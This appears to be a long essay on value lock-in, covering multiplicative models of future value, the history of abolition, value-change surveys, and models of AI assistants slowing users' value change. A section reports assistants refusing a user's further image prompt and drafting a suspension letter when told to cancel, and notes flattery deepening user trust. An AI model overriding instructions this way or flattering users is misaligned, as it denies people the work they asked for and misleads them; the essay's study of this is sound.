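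One reason is that a pleasant future could have serious flaws that its inhabitants never notice. For example, digital minds may come to vastly outnumber people. If their owners treat them as mere software, most of the population could be much worse off than necessary. But if the minds receive full voting rights, they may soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important.

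Theories of wellbeing pose a similar problem. Hedonists think that only good and bad experiences matter, while others also count knowledge, friendship and beauty. A civilisation that could design its own citizens might fill the world with beings who feel constant bliss but know and love nothing, or with accomplished beings who feel much less joy than they could. Each outcome would waste almost all the value the world could have had by the other theory's standard. The citizens might not complain, because their designers could have made them content.

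Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. They compare it to the wellbeing of someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression or chronic pain. That person's wellbeing may be closer to the average than to that of people with the best lives.

Suppose the value of the future depends on five independent issues, and society handles each one 70% as well as possible. If the five contributed equally to a sum, the future would be worth 70% of the best outcome. If they multiply, it is worth 0.7^5, or about 17%. The table shows how this changes with the number of issues and how well society handles each one.

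| How well society handles each issue | 3 issues | 5 issues | 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

In the paper's own toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

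If something like this is right, a constitution that reflected fairly good values on every issue could still lose most of what was possible.

### When the model fails

The product is a model, offered without proof that value works this way. It fits best where one factor is a condition for all the others. For example, if only conscious beings matter, a galaxy of unconscious machines is worthless however fair and peaceful it is. The model fits worse where one good can make up for another. A society with too little art and a great deal of friendship may be somewhat worse than it could be, but few people would say it had lost most of its value.

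The issues may not be independent either. Suppose society either succeeds or fails completely on each of five issues, with a 70% chance of success on each. If the outcomes are independent, the expected value is again about 17%. If the outcomes all depend on one thing, such as whether society reasons well, society succeeds or fails on all five together and the expected value is 70%.

In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader argues that extreme fragility would also make improvement rather pointless, because correcting one factor would still leave many others wrong. MacAskill replies that this may be true if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five, and that people might also improve all the factors together. A calculation with five factors, each starting at 70%, supports his reply. Perfecting one factor raises the total value from 17% to 24%, while improving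 all five to 90% raises it to 59%. Under this model, better methods of reflection are therefore more promising than a campaign to get one value right.

The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so its result can't be negative, and it leaves out futures worse than extinction. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because they think them very unlikely or unimportant.

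The largest exception concerns moral views that are easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if few do. The utilitarian view that more happiness is always better, without limit, is very fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

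An easygoing view would probably need to cap value at a level that a common-sense utopia could come close to. The authors argue that most views with a cap are fussy anyway. Suppose first that the cap applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and a curve that eventually levels off is almost straight over such a short stretch, so twice as much good done by humanity would still count for about twice as much.

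Suppose instead that the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes. The view might limit the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately. If one happy solar system takes the future more than halfway to the limit on goods, then by symmetry one miserable solar system does the same for the limit on bads. Misery around just one star would then keep a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars from reaching a mostly-great future.

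A view that first subtracts the bad from the good, and applies the ceiling only to the result, is easygoing, because a large civilisation could contain a good deal of misery and still be close to the best possible. The authors object that if good and bad were exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, adding a single happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. A reader of their summary proposes avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill replies that Yew-Kwang Ng has already proposed a similar view, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive.

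These are real problems for easygoing views, but fussy views also have serious ones. A view that sets no upper limit on how good a future can be can rank a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill also restrict their survey to views that can compare every pair of futures, so someone who thinks some futures are incomparable need not accept the result.

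It is also unclear what to do when one is unsure which view is right. In one of the authors' examples, a person gives equal credence to three views, which value a common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. Averaging these gives 0.53, so she would count the utopia as mostly great. The authors reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of the view that sets no upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods the authors find more plausible give that view more influence, though they call the whole subject "very thorny".

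People may still hit the target even if it is narrow. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. The claim that we should expect to miss the target assumes that nobody tries harder than people do now to find out what is best and bring it about. A permanent constitution would be a poor way to reach the target unless its founders already knew where it was.

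### When is waiting worth the risk?

Waiting gives people a chance to improve their values, but they may lose everything in the meantime. Suppose the future depends on only two issues, and today's values would achieve 70% of the best possible result on the first and 40% on the second. On the multiplicative model, making those values permanent now is worth 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28 of the best outcome. If successful reflection would raise both figures to 80%, the result would be worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If p is the chance of losing everything before reflection is finished, waiting is worth (1 − p) × 0.64. This is more than 0.28 as long as p is less than 1 − 0.28/0.64, or about 56%.

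If reflection improved the first issue to 80% but made no progress on the second, its value would be only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The highest acceptable risk would then fall to 12.5%. The result of reflection might also be uncertain, as in the two middle rows below.

| What happens if nothing is lost | Expected value | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection improves both issues | 0.64 | 56% |
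| An even chance of improving both, or of finding nothing better and keeping today's values | 0.46 | 39% |
| An even chance of improving both, or of drifting to values worth 0.14 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Reflection improves only one issue | 0.32 | 12.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how much reflection would improve on today's values. The more improvement people expect, the more risk they should accept for the sake of reflecting, from very little to a great deal. The difference between the second and third rows shows why it matters whether a society can tell value drift from progress, and whether it can return to its old values if reflection leads nowhere.

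A long deliberation needs a low yearly risk. If people reflected for 10,000 years, as MacAskill once imagined, keeping the total risk of losing everything to 56% would require a yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 12,000. Keeping it to 12.5% would require no more than about 1 in 75,000. Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters, about 1 in a million a year, is well below both limits. Risks from war and technology could easily exceed them.

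The calculation favours deliberation by treating the loss as worth 0, like extinction. If the loss were a lasting tyranny worth −0.2, the limit in the first row would fall from 56% to about 43%. But the calculation also favours early commitment by assuming that making values permanent removes the danger completely. A society with fixed values could still destroy itself, so only the extra risk from waiting should count against deliberation. The strongest arguments for committing early are reasons to think this extra risk is large.

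### What if there are no moral facts?

Many people doubt that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are none, it may seem that today's values cannot be wrong and that there is nothing to discover by reflecting on them. Williams doesn't try to answer this objection. He writes for readers who share his belief in objective morality, and he concedes that anyone who rejects it can avoid the conclusion of his disjunctive argument.

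MacAskill suggests that people who don't believe in moral facts can think of the correct moral view as the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. A moral error is then a value that a person would reject if she had better information, thought more clearly and reflected for longer. This assumes that reflection would lead her to a reasonably definite answer, which is disputed.

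People can clearly make errors in this sense. Williams mentions people who supported genocide because they believed that all Jews belonged to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. That belief was false whether or not morality is objective, and at least some of them would have rejected genocide if they had known the truth. People can also hold values because they reasoned badly or never thought about those whom the values harm.

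The translation weakens the inductive argument, which now requires showing that the Romans themselves would have rejected slavery after enough reflection, not just that people condemn it today. Nobody knows how many Romans would have. The translation weakens the disjunctive argument less, since a person can still doubt whether each of her own views would survive reflection and multiply the probabilities.

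The translation also makes error relative to a person or group. Two people might each lose something different if values became permanent. And it gives someone no reason to wait if he is satisfied with his present values and doesn't care what he would think after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people are like this, and would find their more reflective selves undesirably alien. Such a person still has reason to oppose lock-in by anyone else, but no reason of this kind to refuse a permanent constitution he wrote himself.

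### Are some values secure enough to keep?

Another objection is that some of today's values are not in doubt, even though others are wrong. For example, it is hard to imagine an argument that would show slavery to be acceptable. If a ban on slavery is right, making it permanent would do no harm, and it would protect people from a future ruler who wanted to bring slavery back.

The arguments from error show that at least one of today's values is probably wrong, but people can still be nearly certain about particular values. A founder who is 99.9% confident in one value runs only a small risk of error by making it permanent. This is a good objection to any claim that people should keep every value open.

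However, the risk grows with the number of values she fixes. If she fixes 100 such values and the errors are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. People have often felt certain of values that their descendants found abhorrent, so she should be less confident than she feels.

Even if we can be confident in a value, we may not know how it applies to unfamiliar cases. Like the constitution that protected "persons", a ban on slavery may not settle whether a company can own a digital mind that it designed to enjoy its work. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if the being is happy and willing. A permanent ban that protects only humans may therefore allow a new kind of slavery, while one that protects every mind may forbid relationships that people would have judged harmless after reflection. The founders could make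 the ban permanent for the cases they understand and let later generations extend it, which would keep most of the protection with much less risk.

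## What does the history of changing values show?

The case for waiting assumes that values will tend to improve if people leave them open. Judging that from history requires asking how much values change, whether a given change was inevitable, and whether it was an improvement. These questions are easy to confuse. Values that changed a great deal could still have changed in a different direction, and people who hold the new values will usually call the change progress, whatever it was.

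### Did slavery have to end?

Slavery is the best test because opinion about it changed so completely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes slavery as a norm of human societies that is as old as human history. Before the eighteenth century, he says, people objected only to particular practices in particular places, and no movement tried to end slavery everywhere. For example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire from 1833, and today slavery is illegal in every country.

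This was moral progress by the standard that every person has an equal claim to freedom. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses this example to argue that even changes that now seem inevitable may have been contingent, meaning that they could easily have gone otherwise.

The best-known argument that slavery was doomed comes from the historian Eric Williams. His *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argues that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable. Few historians now accept this. MacAskill, who relies on Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977), notes that in the years before abolition British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Ending slavery raised the price of sugar in British shops by about half. The government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40% of its annual spending, and for 60 years Britain spent almost 2%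 of its national income on suppressing the slave trade.

Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. He acknowledges that it had become less profitable in some places, such as Barbados, and that Britain had strategic reasons for abolishing the slave trade in 1807.

Machines might still have made slavery unprofitable later. MacAskill doubts that they would have ended it, because much unpleasant work is still not mechanised. In the American South, machines took over the cotton harvest only after the Second World War. Slave owners have also used people for work that machines did not threaten to replace. In ancient Greece, enslaved people worked as craftsmen, bankers and civil servants.

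A better argument for inevitability is that liberal ideas were spreading, and that people who believed in equal rights could not defend slavery forever. MacAskill attributes this argument to the historian David Eltis. There is little sign that antislavery campaigns arose independently in several countries, which would have made the argument much stronger. French thinkers such as Condorcet condemned slavery, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded France's abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting the British campaigner Thomas Clarkson. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it for good until 1848.

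Liberal societies can also live with inconsistency for a long time. The United States Constitution still permits forced labour as a punishment for crime.

### Brown's explanation

Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American Revolution created the conditions for the British abolition campaign. Many Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but everyone in the empire except the enslaved benefited from it, so few people wanted to raise the subject. The quarrel with the colonies made it useful to raise, as American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade and the British blamed American planters for slavery.

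After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade also served people's other aims. Evangelicals hoped to make piety fashionable, and Quakers hoped to strengthen their identity as a separate people. Clarkson, in his early twenties, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown thinks people rarely act on a moral belief unless doing so also serves something else they care about, and he doesn't think such motives made anyone insincere.

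Britain then spread abolition abroad. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with Asterisk magazine, Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. If he is right, the worldwide ban depended on a campaign in Britain and on Britain becoming the world's strongest power after 1815.

Brown is less consistent about how unlikely the changes of the nineteenth century were. He told 80,000 Hours that they were "very unlikely", given how the world had looked in the eighteenth. He told Asterisk only that they were not inevitable, and declined to call them unlikely or highly contingent. He also says that nobody can prove or disprove such claims, which seems right, because slavery ended in a single wave and we have no second world to compare with ours. MacAskill sees merit both in the view that liberal ideas made abolition very likely and in the view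 that it depended on one campaign.

The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy points out in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that the two men also emphasise different kinds of contingency, with Brown stressing the unusual moment and MacAskill the choices of activists. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the campaigners' success. If the moment mattered most, people as determined as Clarkson may usually fail, as the Quaker Benjamin Lay seemed to in his own day. After seeing slavery in Barbados in the 1720s, Lay devoted himself to turning other Quakers against it, using theatrical protests that earned him mockery.

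### Late is different from never

Without the British campaign, slavery might have ended anyway, but much later. MacAskill suggests that abolition could have been delayed by centuries or even millennia. This is usually a weaker claim than saying abolition might never have happened, but the possibility of lock-in brings the two claims much closer, because values locked in during the delay could have made slavery permanent.

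Suppose that, without the British campaign, an equally effective one had a 1% chance of starting each year. Slavery would almost certainly end eventually, since the chance that it lasted another 500 years would be less than 1%. But the chance that it lasted another 150 years would be 0.99^150, or about 22%. If somebody made the prevailing values permanent at that point, there would be about a 22% chance that slavery became permanent too.

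Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2* objects that MacAskill credits moral change for the end of slavery, which revolution, war and payments to slave owners brought about. The enslaved people of Haiti overthrew their masters in a revolution that began in 1791, and slavery in the United States ended through civil war. MacAskill does give enslaved rebels some credit, noting that an 1831 rebellion in Jamaica helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery. Still, the objection is a good one, and Brown's evidence supports it. If many people already thought slavery was wrong, the change in the 1780s was largely in their willingness to act. Brown compares them to people today who think eating animals is cruel but do it anyway.

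Reflection alone may not be enough, because a society could spend centuries working out what is right and then not act on it if its most powerful members had nothing to gain.

### Are societies converging on liberal values?

Michael Huemer thinks that explaining reforms one at a time misses a larger pattern. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that humanity is gradually discovering that liberal values are correct. He uses "liberal values" to mean the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless coercion and violence.

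His evidence includes the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Governments in most of the world have abolished judicial torture, women have gained the vote, and people now regard conquerors as criminals instead of admiring them.

Huemer gives three reasons for thinking this is not random. The changes all fit one coherent outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. He argues that genes cannot explain them, because attitudes changed too quickly. For example, nobody thinks American racists suddenly began having fewer children in the 1960s. Economic change might explain the end of slavery, but he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated forces had also spread democracy, discredited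 torture and won women the vote. He prefers a single explanation, that liberalism is true and people can slowly learn moral truths, just as they learned what causes disease.

Brown's history weakens this argument in two places. If other countries abolished slavery because of British pressure or example, their agreement was not independent, unlike that of scientists who repeat an experiment in separate laboratories. Brown also says that the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, so reforms may fit together because one movement inspired and trained the next. That would make their coherence less of a coincidence than Huemer thinks.

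Huemer's stronger point is that liberal values oppose the biases that natural selection and culture both encourage, which lead people to favour their own group and admire victory over others. Liberal values are therefore hard to explain as products of the same bias, and they look more like the result of careful thought. But something other than truth could have produced them. People who trade and live among strangers, for instance, may benefit from rules that protect strangers. Jeroen Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) argues that the historical record fits moral realism less well than Huemer suggests, and that people who deny objective moral truths can explain it better.

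The trend also may not be an improvement by every reasonable standard. Huemer's definition of liberalism covers persons, so a society could become more liberal while treating farmed animals worse.

### What surveys have found since 1981

Surveys can track changes in values more closely than historical records can, though over a much shorter period. The largest source is the World Values Survey, which has covered about 450,000 people in 105 countries since 1981. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used it to argue that people value obedience and the group when they cannot take survival for granted, and put more weight on self-expression and personal freedom as economic development makes them richer and more secure.

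If that were a general law, slavery might have ended without Clarkson once enough people were comfortable. Brown rejects this idea completely, pointing out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery and that Rome was rich and had many slaves. These examples show that a society can become much richer without turning against slavery. They don't quite refute Inglehart, because he is concerned with security across a whole population, and most people in eighteenth-century Britain were poor by modern standards.

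In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part in at least two waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely those averages were spread.

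The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom:

| Question | Growth in the spread between countries, first to last wave |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | 42% |

Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who said that obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

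The survey has added countries over time, and a more varied set of countries would show a wider spread even if nobody had changed their mind. To rule this out, Jackson and Medvedev looked at the 33 countries that had taken part in each of the last three decades with good coverage. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Their other models suggest that divergence has gradually slowed.

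Wealth had different effects in different places. Richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but there was no such pattern in Asia or Africa. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person doubled from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

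As the Hong Kong example shows, values can diverge even when every country is moving in the same direction, if some move faster. So these results do not refute Huemer, who expects convergence to take centuries or millennia. But we would not expect them if contact and prosperity were already making the world's values converge. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed.

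*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a more recent survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules for daily life. It found that these rules had loosened over time. This is compatible with Jackson and Medvedev's result, since countries can become more permissive on average while their values diverge. Rules about everyday behaviour may also change more easily than beliefs about abortion or divorce.

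### Can local values last for centuries?

Other researchers claim that some values have survived for hundreds of years without any technology to preserve them. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) compared German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns where they had not. In the towns with medieval pogroms, there was more violence against Jews in the 1920s and the Nazi Party won more votes. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

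Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) found that the descendants of societies that used the plough still have less equal views about women's roles, even where few people now farm. Ploughing takes strength, so in those societies men tended to work in the fields and women at home.

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts much of this research. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), he points out that places near each other tend to be alike in many ways, so they do not count as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 villages in 20 regions, and all the villages within a region are identical. She has only 20 independent observations. A standard test that treats all the villages as independent will overstate the strength of her result by a factor of about 7 (the square root of 1,000/20), so a result that looks nearly certain could easily be due to chance.

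Kelly generated pairs of random patterns in which nearby places resembled each other, and found that standard tests often reported a strong relationship between unrelated patterns. In most of the 27 published studies he then examined, such random patterns could predict the modern outcome as well as the historical variable did. A follow-up, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Kelly's slides on the follow-up list the plough study and the study of medieval persecution among those he retested.

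The dispute continues, and Timothy Conley and Kelly (2024) have since proposed a new regression method for such data. Neighbouring towns share more of their background than distant countries do, so comparisons between towns should be less vulnerable to this problem. This gives some reason to trust the study of pogroms more than the study of ploughs. But neither study is secure enough to show that values routinely last for centuries on their own, and the weaker link in trading cities suggests that contact with outsiders can erode even a persistent hatred.

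### Why impressions of moral decline are unreliable

Many people are sure they can tell whether morality is improving or declining. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023) collected old and new surveys with about 12.5 million responses. People in at least 60 countries believed that morality was declining, and people had believed this for at least 70 years.

Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at how people had rated the morality of their contemporaries at different times. The ratings had not fallen, as they should have if people had really become less kind and honest. Answers to more concrete questions, such as how often people had carried a stranger's belongings in the past year (cited in Prindle Institute, 2023), showed no decline either.

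They suggest that two familiar biases together produce the illusion. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. Clearer Thinking reran one of the studies and gave it the top score for replicability in *Report #10*, part of a project that repeats recent psychology experiments.

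The result concerns everyday decency, not whether a society is right about slavery or animals. And if people now expect more of each other than they did in 1950, steady ratings could hide a real improvement. But the result shows that a widespread feeling of decline is almost no evidence of actual decline, because people had that feeling throughout a period in which the ratings did not fall. Hanson's claim that modern culture is drifting in a harmful direction therefore needs better support than a feeling, and so does the belief, common among people who approve of recent reforms, that things are obviously getting better.

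### Progress that depends on security

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a theory that could explain both moral progress and its reversal. They focus on one kind of progress, the development of "inclusive" moralities, which extend moral concern to people outside one's own group. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they argue that humans evolved to adjust their morality to their surroundings. Children who grow up with signs that outsiders are dangerous tend to develop a morality that excludes them, while a more inclusive morality can develop when those signs are absent.

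In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell list the conditions that discourage inclusive morality: physical danger, infectious disease, fierce competition between groups for resources, and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation between groups. These conditions were common for most of human history. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, which is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable circumstances. They think that people can lose it if harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that those conditions have returned.

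The twentieth century gives some support to this. More than a century after Britain abolished its slave trade, Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers, who made up a quarter of its workforce at the peak. In 1946, the Soviet Union held about six million people in labour camps. Germany had been one of the most educated countries in the world, but it had also been through defeat, hyperinflation and mass unemployment, and its leaders constantly told people that there was an enemy among them.

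Still, a few examples cannot establish a theory this broad, and Jackson and Medvedev's results suggest that security is not enough to make a society inclusive. Hong Kong became as rich as Canada without becoming as tolerant. The theory is more plausible as an account of what inclusive values need to survive than of what causes them.

### What follows for lock-in

A government that made British values permanent in 1780 would also have made slavery permanent. If abolition was not inevitable, people cannot count on correcting such an error in time, which strengthens the case against locking in values early.

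But the same reading of history makes it harder to trust the alternative of leaving values to chance. If abolition depended on a colonial quarrel and a few ambitious campaigners, we cannot assume that another 10,000 years of accidents will turn out well, because accidents could easily prevent good changes or wipe out good values.

In a simple model, a society's values become either one point better or one point worse each century. If the chances are even, the average society will be no better after 10,000 years than when it started, and 46% of societies will be worse. If the chance of improvement is 55%, the average society gains 10 points, and only about 13% end up worse. Waiting therefore improves values on average only if better arguments have some tendency to win, but over so long a period even a slight tendency makes a large difference.

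On Huemer's account, that tendency already exists. If he is right, humanity would need to avoid catastrophe and lock-in and leave people free to argue, but it would not need an elaborate plan for reflection. Brown's history is less encouraging, because good arguments against slavery had been available for centuries before anyone organised a campaign around them. Anyone who wants deliberation to succeed would have to give people practical reasons to act on what they learn.

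Buchanan and Powell's theory gives a reason besides survival to make the world safe before deliberating. If they are right, frightened people would deliberate poorly and tend to reach conclusions that favour their own group. A society might therefore do better to put off its most permanent decisions during a war or an arms race, even if it had plenty of time to discuss them. It would also need to watch for leaders who exaggerate threats, because on this theory people's moral concern narrows even if they only believe they are in danger.

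## Could AI assistants slow the change of values without anyone intending it?

Ordinary AI assistants might slow the change of values even if nobody wants that, whereas an AGI that enforces a constitution forever needs founders who want their values to last. Suppose a man has used the same assistant for years, and it has learned that he loves barbecue and has no patience with vegetarians. He then begins to wonder whether eating animals is wrong. The assistant still plans his meals around meat, and when he asks about farming, it explains the subject in terms that used to please him. This creates a feedback loop in which the assistant learns his past values, acts and speaks in line with them, and so draws him back towards them.

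Social media feeds may have a similar effect, but they mostly choose among things other people have written. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that the feedback loop could be tighter with an assistant, which can reword its answers to suit the user and may remember past sessions. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, not a measured effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised assistants but concedes that they might make people so comfortable with their current values that they never consider others.

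*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that used a person's history against a new request. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people. In one version, the user's instruction was to cancel, but the assistant wrote a letter asking only for a suspension. 75% of the people who received this letter sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The experiment did not test moral values, but it suggests that people often accept what an assistant writes even when it departs from their instructions.

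### A model of the loop

Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the loop into equations. They represent values as positions in a space with many dimensions, but a single line is enough to show how the model works. It has three positions and three rates:

- V is the user's present values.
- M is the assistant's model of those values.
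- E is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions.
- α, the "alignment strength", is how strongly the assistant draws V towards M.
- λ is the assistant's learning rate, or how quickly M moves towards V.
- w is the user's learning rate, or how quickly experience moves V towards E.

"Alignment strength" is a confusing name, because α measures the assistant's influence on its user and not whether it has the goals its makers intended. If we leave out random noise and the influence of other people, the changes in each step are:

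change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Suppose E moves at a steady speed s. After a while, V and M also move at speed s, each a fixed distance behind. M can keep up that speed only if λ(V − M) = s, so the assistant's model is s/λ behind the user. Putting this into the second equation gives s = w(E − V) − αs/λ, and therefore:

E − V = (s/w)(1 + α/λ)

The paper's own derivation gives the lag as s(α + λ)/(λw), which is the same thing.

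If s is 0.01 and w is 0.1, a user without an assistant is 0.1 behind conditions, or 10 steps. An assistant with λ = 0.05 and α = 0.2 increases the lag to 0.5, or 50 steps. If each step were a month, the user's values would suit the conditions of about four years ago instead of ten months ago.

The table shows the lag for other assistants, with the same s and w.

| Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag if α = 0.05 | Lag if α = 0.2 | Lag if α = 0.4 |
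|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

In this model, an assistant does harm mainly when it has a strong influence on its user and is slow to notice that the user has changed.

The user may have no way to notice the problem. The distance between V and M is s/λ, or 0.2 in the example, whatever the value of α. People in the model use an assistant less as it matches their values less well, but they do not check whether both have fallen behind. With the paper's default settings, a gap of 0.2 means they rely on the assistant about 82% of the time, however far it has held them back. Tomašev and his colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse, because users whose assistant always seems to agree with them will underestimate the gap.

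### Delay or lock-in?

The authors also simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant, whose values varied along 60 dimensions. The stronger the assistants' influence, the worse users fared under changing conditions and the longer they took to recover from a sudden change. Recovery was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 was still badly adapted and using its assistants heavily at the end.

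The effects of a shock always fade in this model, as Tomašev and colleagues prove in their appendix. They describe the second population as trapped, but the run lasted only 120 steps after the shock. With default settings and no further change in conditions, the equations imply that a user without an assistant covers half the distance to the new E in about 14 steps. A user with an assistant takes about 25 steps when α = 0.1 and about 80 when α = 0.5. So an assistant that keeps learning from its user delays change without preventing it. As with abolition, a delay could still have permanent effects if somebody locked in the prevailing values before it ended.

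Two extensions of the model are more worrying. In the first, conditions depend partly on what people value, because laws and institutions follow public opinion. Assistants that slow changes in people's values therefore slow changes in their institutions too, which the paper calls double stagnation. Suppose institutions move towards average opinion at a rate of 0.1 per step, and the other figures are the same as in the example. Without assistants, conditions would change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, and with assistants, at one-sixth of that speed.

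The second extension adds a fixed set of values chosen by the company that makes the assistant. In one case, two groups' circumstances call for values at +1 and −1, and the company's values are at 0. If M moves towards the company's values as fast as it moves towards the user's, and the other rates are the same as in the example, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. If conditions instead kept moving in one direction, the users' values would change only half as fast and fall further behind as long as the company left its own values unchanged. This is much closer to value lock-in than the personal version, though the company could end it at any time by revising its values.

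### When falling behind is a good thing

The model's most important assumption is that conditions determine a best set of values. "Best" here means that people who hold these values get on well with others and prosper, not that the values are morally right. In the British Empire of the 1720s, conditions rewarded people who accepted slavery, so in the model Benjamin Lay's opposition to it would count as a failure to adapt. An assistant that kept reminding Germans in 1935 of what they valued in 1925 would have made them slower to adapt, and some of them might have behaved better as a result.

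The authors acknowledge that the model does not distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that a strong pull towards past values might protect people while a society was abandoning human rights. Whether the lag is morally bad depends on whether values would otherwise have been improving.

The same difficulty affects their main remedy, adaptive alignment. The assistant's influence would weaken while the user's values were far from E and return to normal once he had caught up. The assistant would also learn faster during that time, because otherwise M would stay at the old position and draw him back later. But the assistant would have to know E, so somebody would have to decide which values the new conditions called for. The authors say a real system would need to rely on indirect signals. In the German example, the remedy would have removed the influence of older values just when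 it was most useful.

Making assistants quicker to notice that their users have changed avoids this problem, because it requires no judgement about what users ought to value. The authors warn that very rapid updating might make the system unstable, with values swinging back and forth.

The model also simplifies by assuming that everyone has an assistant and that all assistants are equally influential. Nobody in the model is born or dies, so it leaves out new generations, which are one of the main ways societies change. The paper doesn't measure α for any real assistant, so its results show how such a loop could work but not how strong it is.

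### When everyone consults the same system

In the basic DeepMind model, each assistant holds its user to his own past, so differences between people can survive. If everyone consults one system that learns from them all, those differences may disappear. Qiu, He and colleagues (*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, 2025) argue that such a system could entrench false beliefs across a whole population.

In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence and tells a chatbot what she believes, and the chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her opinion, so she counts some of her evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from her exaggerated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

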